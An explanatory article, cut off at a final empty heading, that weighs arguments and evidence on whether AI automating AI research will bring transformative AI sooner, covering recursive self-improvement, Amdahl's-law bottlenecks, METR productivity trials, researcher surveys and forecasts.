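# Skepticism that automated AI research will shorten AI timelines

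## The argument that AI will speed up its own development

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive, and a short timeline puts its arrival within about five years. Many people with short timelines extrapolate from past progress and also expect AI systems to take over much of AI research, so that each generation helps produce the next one sooner. The Transformer news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* identifies this expectation as the premise of two widely read forecasts, the scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *Situational Awareness*.

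Skeptics of the argument mostly accept that AI already helps researchers, but they doubt that this help will make advanced AI arrive much sooner. Some still expect dramatic change within a few years, so doubting the argument doesn't necessarily mean doubting AI in general.

### What AI researchers do

Economists who study automation usually break a job into its tasks. The standard American source, O\*NET, does this for about 1,000 jobs, but its entries are far too coarse for AI research. A finer list appears in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, sorted more than sixty tasks at the leading AI companies into six phases. Take a team that suspects a model would learn faster if it met its training data in a different order:

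- Decide: the team's leaders choose what to work on, what to continue, and who gets people and computing power. Here they grant the idea a month.
- Design: researchers turn the hunch into a testable idea and an engineering specification.
- Build: they write the code and assemble the datasets.
- Run: they start the training and the tests, watch for failures, and keep the hardware healthy. Serving finished models to users also belongs to this phase.
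- Analyze: they work out whether the new order helped, and whether it would still help in a much larger model.
- Communicate: they report the finding, and colleagues respond with feedback and decisions.

The cycle then starts again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the goal as getting one more improvement into a core model, and warns that a failure at any step can hold up the whole cycle. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers reported that they come up with hypotheses quickly and spend most of their time on implementation. AI has so far helped most with implementation, which is one reason optimists expect large gains.

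In a training run, computers feed a model text or other data and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions improve. The final training run of a flagship model is expensive, and a company does one only occasionally. Researchers also run many experiments, which are usually smaller training runs that test an idea before it is used in the flagship model. These experiments use most of the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI put 90% of its research computing power into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. Economists of AI call the computing power used for experiments "experimental compute".

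A company can make a better model by spending more computing power on it, or by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second kind of progress. It is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, so a method that halves the computing power doubles the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as a benchmark. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Automated research would affect algorithmic efficiency most directly, since better methods come from ideas and experiments, while getting more chips requires factories and money.

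To tell whether AI itself is improving faster, forecasters need a measure of its ability, and two recur throughout the debate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for general ability that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The time horizon, from the AI evaluation organization METR, is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of 12 hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes.

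Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, traces the rise in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the upper end of what its tasks could measure. Length is only one part of difficulty, however. Epoch AI objects that METR's tasks leave out much of what research involves, such as running five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

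### Good's idea, and three claims that people run together

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good tacitly assumed the process repeats, with each machine building the next.

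Repeated improvement does not guarantee an explosion, because each round might bring a smaller gain than the last, or take longer. The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this point in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). People have always used tools to improve tools, Hanson argued, and the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help a team build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with video conferencing and hypertext. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically more productive even at making tools. Yudkowsky thought the difference between such cases and an explosion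 depended largely on how fast and how fully a system's output feeds back into the system.

The current name for Good's process is recursive self-improvement, or RSI, and the phrase now covers at least three claims of very different strength.

The mildest claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that AI helps people do AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies.

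A bolder claim is that AI will do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between research that could be automated and research that has been. They consider AI research automatable once AI can match human researchers' contributions at equal cost, but a company might keep people on for years afterwards because of regulation or slowness to change.

The boldest claim is that progress then keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation does not guarantee this. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, even a fully automated laboratory slows down. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.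 Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects AI's ability to reach infinity, as some of the equations imply it will; the modelers expect their equations to stop fitting reality before then.

METR found that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback at all, while others reserve it for full autonomy or for growth faster than exponential. This causes much confusion, because readers can mistake evidence for the weakest claim, such as a company's report that AI writes most of its code, for evidence of the strongest.

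### Timelines and takeoff

How much a research speedup shortens AI timelines depends on both its size and when it begins. Suppose that AI that can do all AI research is six years away at today's pace. If AI doubles the pace of research from now on, that milestone arrives in three years. If the doubling starts only after four years, the remaining two years of work take one year, and the milestone arrives in year five. In general, speeding up research by a factor of *s* when *w* years of work remain saves *w*(1 − 1/*s*) years. Even an infinite speedup can save no more than one year if it begins when one year of work remains.

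A speedup that begins after full automation shortens the takeoff, the period between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability, but it cannot make full automation arrive sooner. If a forecaster counts AI as transformative only some way into the takeoff, a faster takeoff also shortens the timeline to transformative AI. Still, skepticism about timelines is mainly doubt about speedups before full automation, while skepticism about an intelligence explosion concerns what happens afterwards.

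Doubting that highly capable AI will arrive soon is separate from doubting that it will cause a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, language-model researcher Nathan Lambert allows that AI could soon pass a common threshold for artificial general intelligence, by becoming a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, but he expects no fast takeoff. It is just as coherent to think that full automation might be decades away and then cause a very rapid takeoff.

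### The argument in steps

The case that AI will bring its own arrival forward consists of five premises and a conclusion. Skeptics have an objection to each.

1. AI automates AI research early, ahead of most other skilled work. Skeptics object that forecasters extrapolate what benchmarks can easily score, and that research contains a great deal that they cannot.
2. Faster tasks mean faster research. The objection is that when coding speeds up, the work that has not sped up, such as choosing projects and checking results, sets the pace.
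3. AI also supplies the judgment and the new ideas. Skeptics answer that AI does best on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can score, and that neither originality nor research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, is such a task.
4. Computing power does not choke the gain. Against this, skeptics note that an idea is worth little until someone tests it, and that a thousand digital researchers would have to share the same chips.
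5. Returns do not run out. The objection is that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the one before.
6. Therefore transformative AI arrives sooner than the earlier trend would suggest. A skeptic can accept some speedup and still reply that it will start too late, or prove too small, to move the date by much.

The strong form of premise 5 matters for self-sustaining acceleration, but a single lasting gain in research speed brings the date forward even if returns diminish. Someone who rejects only premise 5 therefore still accepts a somewhat earlier date. Premise 2 matters more for timelines, because without it faster coding does not speed up research at all.

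The two sides disagree most about premise 3. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concedes that choosing which problems to work on is still a human job and may be the part that matters most. But it argues that "eureka" moments are rare. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, AI that never learned to choose problems well would still speed up research, because people could spend their time on the small fraction of work that sets direction while AI did the rest. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, similarly argues that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to in order to automate its own development.

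That answer depends on how much AI labor one person can usefully direct. Lambert writes in Interconnects that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and that some researchers can get more out of 30 or 40. Very few could think up 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI managers to hit the same limit before long. If Lambert is right, the human share of the work still limits how fast the rest can go, even though it takes few hours.

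### Who stands where in late 2026

In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported strong progress toward its goal of an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the second goal as a system that would choose what to investigate and run the experiments itself, with less human supervision. According to OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

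Clark goes further, forecasting a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. OpenAI's target has a similar date but is for a system that works under human supervision. Clark bases the forecast largely on public benchmarks of coding and engineering, and admits that it is unclear how much of research beyond engineering AI can automate.

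In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert predicts "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to building AI but friction cancels much of the gain. He names three sources of friction: AI can automate only narrow parts of research, each additional agent adds less, and people will still decide who gets expensive computing power. He expects that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

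Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* and expect society to take decades to adapt to it. In his 2026 conference address, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but denies that it would automatically lead to humanlike AI or superintelligence. If a company announced that its AI had built a successor, he notes, the AI might merely have generated many small tweaks, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. That would fall far short of replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas contribute to AI. This method could greatly improve speed and efficiency because a program can check them, but Narayanan sees no comparable way to improve creativity.

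Other skeptics focus on the inputs to AI research. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, points to "data and compute bottlenecks". Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Ege Erdil and co-authors on a possible shortage of high-quality data and on the historical returns to software research, which look too low to sustain an acceleration without other feedback loops.

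Some people take a middle position, accepting that automation would make research faster but expecting something to keep the speedup from compounding. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* names the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and a shortage of computing power as the most likely obstacles. In a note that METR published, two of its researchers who co-wrote the economic analysis with Cunningham's group review these and other obstacles. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

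## Whether AI research will be automated early or late

The premise that AI will automate AI research before most other skilled work is about order more than dates. Both sides usually compare AI research with remote work, meaning any job a person can do entirely from a computer, such as bookkeeping, customer support or most office management. The order matters because a speedup saves time only on the work still left when it begins. Automated research can therefore bring forward the automation of all remote work only if AI masters research first.

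### The case for early

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give four reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital, much of it has clear measures of success, a company that automates it gains an edge over its rivals, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own work and expertise in it. The co-authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, two companies that are trying to automate AI research.

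Being digital makes AI research easiest to automate if the research consists largely of programming. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball asks readers to accept that much of it does. Ball pictures a company with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of whom look for efficiency gains within current methods while 200 look for new methods. Both groups design experiments, write code, run it and write up the results. Clark adds that many of the tasks researchers do, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person only a few hours, well within the length of task that AI models can now handle.

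Ball also notes that in early 2026 models were still unreliable at running experiments over several days and rarely came up with interesting hypotheses. Ball expects that if computing power stays scarce, people will keep arguing over who gets it, which looks much harder to automate than coding.

Automatic scoring matters because developers now train models by giving them many problems and reinforcing the attempts that score well. Field (2026) points out in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that programming suits this method because code either runs or fails, while success in literature or art is largely subjective. Models have improved quickly at programming. Clark cites SWE-Bench, a test made of real problems from open-source software. The best model solved about 2% of them in late 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% in 2026. On an Anthropic test that asks a model to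 speed up the training code of a small language model, the average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make that code four times faster.

Companies also have commercial reasons to automate AI research early, according to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If the first AI workers are expensive to run, companies will use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers often earn a great deal. AI research is also less regulated than professions where the law requires a human to do certain tasks. Mistakes do less harm in research than in surgery, because a few excellent ideas make up for many bad ones.

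Reed (2026) rejects much of the wider argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*, but explains why code is special as training data. Most writing about a job describes it from the outside, whereas a program is the finished work itself, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to do what programmers do. AI companies can also create practice tasks for models. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, an employee of a leading company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores.

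Clark puts the chance that AI will be able to build its own successor at 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. The 2027 estimate is lower because Clark thinks research still requires creativity. If no such system exists by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that current methods have a basic flaw and that people will have to invent something new to fix it.

### The case for late

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose startup Mechanize builds training tasks for AI, made the best-known case against the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else" in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Their main example is the medical scientist, a job for which O\*NET lists 14 tasks. They judged that abstract reasoning is enough for only six of them, such as writing articles. Only one of the five most important tasks is among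 those six. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies.

The example is a poor match for AI research, which doesn't involve handling tissue or toxins. But AI research does require other skills on their list, including operating complicated software through a screen, coordinating with colleagues, and keeping a long project on course. Ordinary office work requires these skills too. Erdil and Barnett argue that by the time AI has all of them, it will already be able to do a large share of other jobs.

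In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) expects AI research to be not much easier to automate than remote work in general, because real workplaces are messy in ways that a view of research as coding plus reasoning misses. To estimate when remote work will be automated, Erdil compares the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with the roughly $20 trillion a year that remote jobs pay worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that sum in seven or eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and arrives at a median of about 20 years, with roughly a 30% chance of automation within ten.

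Early automation of AI research would undermine this forecast, so Erdil estimates its likelihood separately. He gives about a 10% chance that, for at least a few months in the next decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He admits that his arguments against such a speedup, which include shortages of computing power and data, are "not very strong".

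Barnett and Erdil can agree that AI research will not be the first job automated and still disagree about when other jobs will be. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett says the two of them held the most opposed views at Epoch AI, where both worked, with Erdil expecting the slowest progress and Barnett close to the fastest.

Another obstacle is that researchers write down only part of what they know. A code repository holds the change a team accepted, but it seldom shows which other ideas the team considered or why an experienced colleague thought one of them hopeless. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought replies that AI companies are unusually well placed to overcome this, because their own staff produce examples of how people conduct AI research. The written record is probably getting richer, too, since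 researchers who correct an AI agent have to put the correction into words.

Events since 2025 have weakened one part of the case that AI research will be automated late. Erdil told Transformer that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks on its own, and that automating all of AI research would be "vastly more difficult". Within about a year, Chan and colleagues report, staff at the leading companies were delegating core research tasks to teams of AI systems. The larger claim, about automating all of AI research, remains open. In October 2026 David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI still answered "not yet" to whether AI can automate AI research.

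Erdil and Barnett also focus mainly on full automation. A commenter on the forum post objected that they treat work as either automated or not, and neglect what people and AI can do together. This is a serious gap for timelines, because AI that does most of research while people do the rest might arrive years before AI that can do all remote work, and could bring that later date forward if it made research much faster. Erdil and Barnett reply that earlier partial automation, from software libraries to AI coding tools, brought only marginal gains.

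### One job: finding out why a training run failed

A concrete example makes both cases easier to judge. Suppose a company is nine days into training a model when the model's error at predicting text, which should fall steadily, suddenly jumps. Engineers read the logs and list possible causes. A chip may have started returning wrong numbers, a batch of training text may be corrupt, the latest code change may contain a bug, or the training process may be adjusting the model's internal numbers too much at each step. The engineers go back to a copy of the model saved before the jump and rerun the next few hours of training, changing one possible cause at a time, until the jump disappears.

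This job fits the case for early automation almost perfectly. Every step happens on a computer, a program can detect the jump, and the rerun shows whether the fix worked. The company also has logs from earlier failures and knows how its engineers dealt with them. AI was already helping with similar work in 2025. Toner and colleagues quote Anthropic's account that its security engineers solved problems three times as fast when they gave Claude their error reports as when they spent 10 to 15 minutes scanning by hand.

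Suppose the run finishes without any alarm, but the model turns out slightly worse than the team expected. The cause may be a hidden bug or a bad idea, and no simple score distinguishes the two. Someone needs a sense of what the result should have been, may have to ask the colleague who last worked on the data, and must decide whether finding the cause is worth another week of computing. The logs contain little of the information needed for this. Toner and colleagues class watching for crashes and fixing bugs as engineers' work, but interpreting unexpected results and allocating computing power as scientists' work.

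AI has not yet mastered debugging, even when the results can be checked. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days. OpenAI must have had some way to grade those tasks, so finding the cause of a silent failure that nobody has yet explained is presumably harder.

Diagnosing a silent failure takes skills similar to those an accountant uses to find a small error in the books, or an IT manager uses to trace an outage. This supports Erdil and Barnett's claim that AI research and other remote work require overlapping bundles of skills. But AI research requires no selling and little contact with anyone outside the company, so AI might master it before it can do all remote work. AI will most likely learn to diagnose crashes well before it learns most office work, and to diagnose silent failures at about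 the same time as it learns other expert jobs.

### Whether skill at research spreads to other work

Reed doubts that AI would quickly gain general ability even if it took over AI research within a few years. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

Reed observes that models get good at what they can practice. They could outscore law graduates on the bar exam while being far from able to practice law. For most jobs, AI companies have descriptions and advice but no record of the work being done, which Reed compares to training a chess program on commentary rather than games. Learning more efficiently from data does not make up for these missing records.

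Reed argues that simulation would not fill the gap either. Automated researchers could not tell whether a model had improved at a task they could not observe, and some information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until someone tries to sell them something. Researchers isolated from the economy would therefore raise test scores more than real ability. SWE-Bench is a small example, since the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that the automatic graders accept. Reed concludes that AI will gain most abilities slowly, through use in real businesses, and that automating AI research will not bring superintelligence soon afterwards.

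One objection is that a good enough AI researcher would invent a better way to learn. People take up unfamiliar jobs without studying millions of examples, and AI that learned as quickly could pick up a trade on the job. Reed answers that finding the best learning method would require testing candidates on a varied set of real problems. One reader of the essay questioned whether generality grows smoothly with data, citing "grokking", in which a model's ability to generalize improves suddenly. Nobody knows where such a threshold might lie for broad skills.

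The workshop participants also disagreed on this point. Some thought it obvious that AI highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other tasks, while others expected each new field to need costly data collection. Toner and colleagues say it would help to know how much data AI needs to learn a new task, and how heavily progress in a field depends on trial and error, with each experiment shaping the next. If new fields need a lot of data or slow experiments, large effects outside AI companies will lag behind automation inside them.

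Reed's argument is most convincing for work whose success only outsiders can judge, like running a restaurant or winning an election. It is weaker for office work that AI companies do themselves. Reed concedes that these companies can learn from being their own customers in coding and some legal and marketing work. Narrow research skill would therefore probably hold back AI's wider effects on the economy more than it would hold back the automation of remote work.

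### What 25 researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits. Seventeen described a similar sequence, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then works more and more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. One company researcher thought that a model really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at AI research.

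The researchers disagreed about whether there is a clear path to AI that matches human researchers. Of the 21 who addressed the question, Field counts 12 who expected existing scaling trends to continue until AI reached that level. Most company researchers saw a clear path, while the academics were more divided and several named major obstacles. One professor, who pictured automated research as a huge search through possible settings, saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognize such ideas in advance.

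Fifteen interviewees distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Sixteen voiced doubts about runaway growth, but only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. A startup founder came close to Erdil's position, suggesting that AI could make all the improvements it needed to itself only when its abilities became more even, and that until then it would get stuck wherever it was weak.

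These counts come from a small and unusual group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts and recommendations, including contacts from a training program for AI safety researchers, so people who already took the idea seriously may be overrepresented. One author devised the categories alone, and Anthropic's Claude helped to sort the answers. The interviewees' explanations for the split between companies and universities were that believers tend to join companies, that company staff see progress first, and that companies have an incentive to exaggerate.

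In 2024 Epoch AI noted that researchers' predictions for when every task in AI research would be automated ranged from years to centuries. AI has since reached some of the milestones that Field's interviewees proposed. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a system that edits code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change, and starts again. His system shows that the whole cycle can run without a person at each step, but it works on the kind of task that a program can score.

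### Why the same evidence fits rival views

Toner and colleagues' closed workshop in July 2025 brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. Participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds, of which Toner and colleagues describe four. To compare them, suppose that AI already does 80% of research tasks and people do the rest.

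| Picture | What happens to the remaining 20% | What happens to the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI soon learns these tasks too | It keeps rising, because each improvement speeds up the next |
| Fizzle | AI learns many of these tasks too | It rises at first, then levels off as gains shrink |
| Amdahl's law | People keep doing these tasks | People set the limit |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new tasks that AI cannot do | It may become very fast, with people still central |

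Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a process that cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. If AI automated 80% of research tasks, and all the tasks originally took equal time and had to be done one after another, research would become only five times faster even if AI did its share instantly.

An observer who learns that AI does 80% of the tasks in AI research cannot tell from that whether the rest will be automated soon. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will say that progress on the first 80% will help to automate the rest. A skeptic can answer that companies have automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so quick progress only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Setbacks are also ambiguous. In 2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which could suggest limited general intelligence or poor software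 tools that developers would soon improve.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching how fast AI advances through four levels of research work: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them, and setting a research program's direction. When they wrote, they knew of benchmarks for the lower two levels but none for the upper two. Clear evidence about the upper levels may therefore appear only shortly before full automation. A more practical sign, which companies could report sooner, is whether their researchers keep finding new work that only people can do after handing tasks to AI.

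## How much AI speeds up AI researchers today

Estimates from 2026 of how much AI speeds up people's work range from a few percent to severalfold. Much of this variation is due to people measuring different things and giving them similar names.

### From faster coding to faster research

Coding uplift is how many times faster people program with AI than without it. Labor uplift is the same measure for all of researchers' work, including reading, planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. Research speedup is how many times faster AI research as a whole advances because of AI. It is usually smaller than either uplift because research also needs compute to run experiments, and an agent that writes the code for an experiment in minutes does little to make the experiment run faster.

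Suppose a project used to take ten working days, four of them spent coding. If AI makes coding four times faster and the other work takes as long as before, the project takes seven days, a speedup of 1.43. If coding became instant, the project would still take six days, a speedup of 1.67.

In general, let *s* be the share of working time that went into the tasks AI speeds up, and *k* how many times faster those tasks become. Then:

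speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

In this formula, which is Amdahl's law, 1 − *s* is the work that continues at its old pace, and *s*/*k* is the time the faster work still takes. Once coding is fast, making it faster adds little. Raising *k* from 4 to 40 in the ten-day project increases the speedup only from 1.43 to 1.64. Using AI to speed up more of the project helps far more. If AI made 80% of the project four times faster, the speedup would be 2.5.

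In the formula, *s* has to be the share of time the team spent on coding before AI. With AI, the same team spends only 14% of its time on coding, and using 14% in the formula would give a speedup of 1.12. Asking researchers how they divide their time today therefore gives the wrong input.

Converting labor uplift into research speedup requires an assumption about computing power. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speedup is roughly labor uplift to the power 0.55, multiplied by growth in computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a labor uplift of 1.43 becomes a research speedup of about 1.22. On these assumptions, coding four times faster speeds up research by only about a fifth, and doubling the speed of research would take a labor uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are rough judgments,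 and people who think computing power is scarcer would use a lower exponent for labor.

### When the formula misleads

The bottleneck formula holds only if researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but faster coding changes what they do. For example, a researcher who used to spend a day working out which of five settings was most promising may now have an agent write and launch tests of all five. Code has then replaced some of the thinking, so the real gain is larger than the formula gives.

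Anthropic's code output suggests that this happens on a large scale. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would let researchers finish only twice as many projects, using twice as much code. As Kwa points out, an eightfold rise would then be impossible.

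Kwa therefore uses a model in which coding and other work can partly replace each other. Economists call the ease of replacement the elasticity of substitution. It is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and it rises as one becomes a better stand-in for the other. When the elasticity is 1, labor uplift equals the rise in code output raised to the power of coding's old share of the time. Eight to the power 0.5 is 2.83. Kwa then works out what an eightfold rise in output would imply for other elasticities:

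| Elasticity of substitution | Coding uplift needed for eightfold output | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Labor uplift barely changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their hours away from coding, so only an enormous coding uplift could have produced eight times the code, and the hours it freed went into other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers program most of the day and a modest coding uplift is enough. The stability is partly luck, because eight is close to 7.4 (*e*²), the rise in output at which labor uplift varies least. If output had risen by a very different amount, labor uplift would vary more.

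The formula can also mislead because people start doing work they would once have skipped. Suppose an agent takes an hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a person ten hours, and the team would never have spent more than two hours on it. The agent is ten times as fast as a person, but the gain in value is at most twofold. Kwa gives examples of such barely useful code at METR, including a tool that maps how a project's tasks depend on one another.

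AI may also write more lines of code than a person would to do the same job. In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, which is near the middle of that range, its real output has risen by a factor of 4.4 and labor uplift is about 2.

Kwa settles on a labor uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, partly because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters. Help with other tasks would raise that number. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" a lasting doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa sees no conflict with the 2.5 estimate, because under Greenblatt's rule even a labor uplift of 2.83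 speeds up research by a factor of only 1.77.

### What randomized trials found

METR ran the best-known experiment on how much AI speeds up coding between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown result is now outdated because it concerns the tools of early 2025, but the gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is a reason for caution about every survey since.

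In August 2025 METR began a larger trial, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (a speedup of about 1.2x), and new ones took 4% less (about 1.04x). Both confidence intervals included zero change.

METR considers these estimates too low, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the study. More developers than before refused to join, because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they left out some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. The time measurements were also unreliable, because developers who ran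 several agents at once often did unrelated work while they waited.

Nobody knows how much these problems lowered the estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) fills in the missing tasks and developers with assumptions that deliberately favor AI, and still estimates a speedup of only about 20%. But the tools date from late 2025, the participants were open-source developers, and METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the gain. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be even harder, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

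### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but respondents have to guess how their work would have gone without it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about value, including how many people with the same skills but no AI the team would need to replace the respondent. The median answers to these questions fell between 1.4 and 2.

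METR thinks the value figures are closer to what matters for AI research, but has doubts about them too. Only about 2% of the people it contacted by email replied. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also looked at the public work of two respondents who had reported at least tenfold gains, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent remembered a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown, though among different people.

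Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey gave a much higher figure, a geometric mean of 4x. (A geometric mean is less affected by a few huge answers than an ordinary average.) Some forecasters treat this figure as coding uplift, while Kwa takes it to mean total output. METR suspects that respondents compare the time AI takes with the time the same tasks would take by hand, which would count the full time needed to build unnecessary dashboards by hand. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey, used in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size and question framing.

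Other estimates are lower. Greenblatt privately put the uplift for AI research labor as a whole at 1.7 times. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that makes research about 1.34 times faster if computing power stays the same. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40% of the team for three months of access to the best agents. If 60% of a team with agents can match the whole team without them, the labor uplift is 1.67 times.

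People can misjudge a hypothetical trade as easily as their own speed, so the agreement between these numbers is only mildly reassuring. For the first half of 2026, a labor uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 fits the evidence better than METR's 1.04 or Anthropic's 4.

### What OpenAI's agents did

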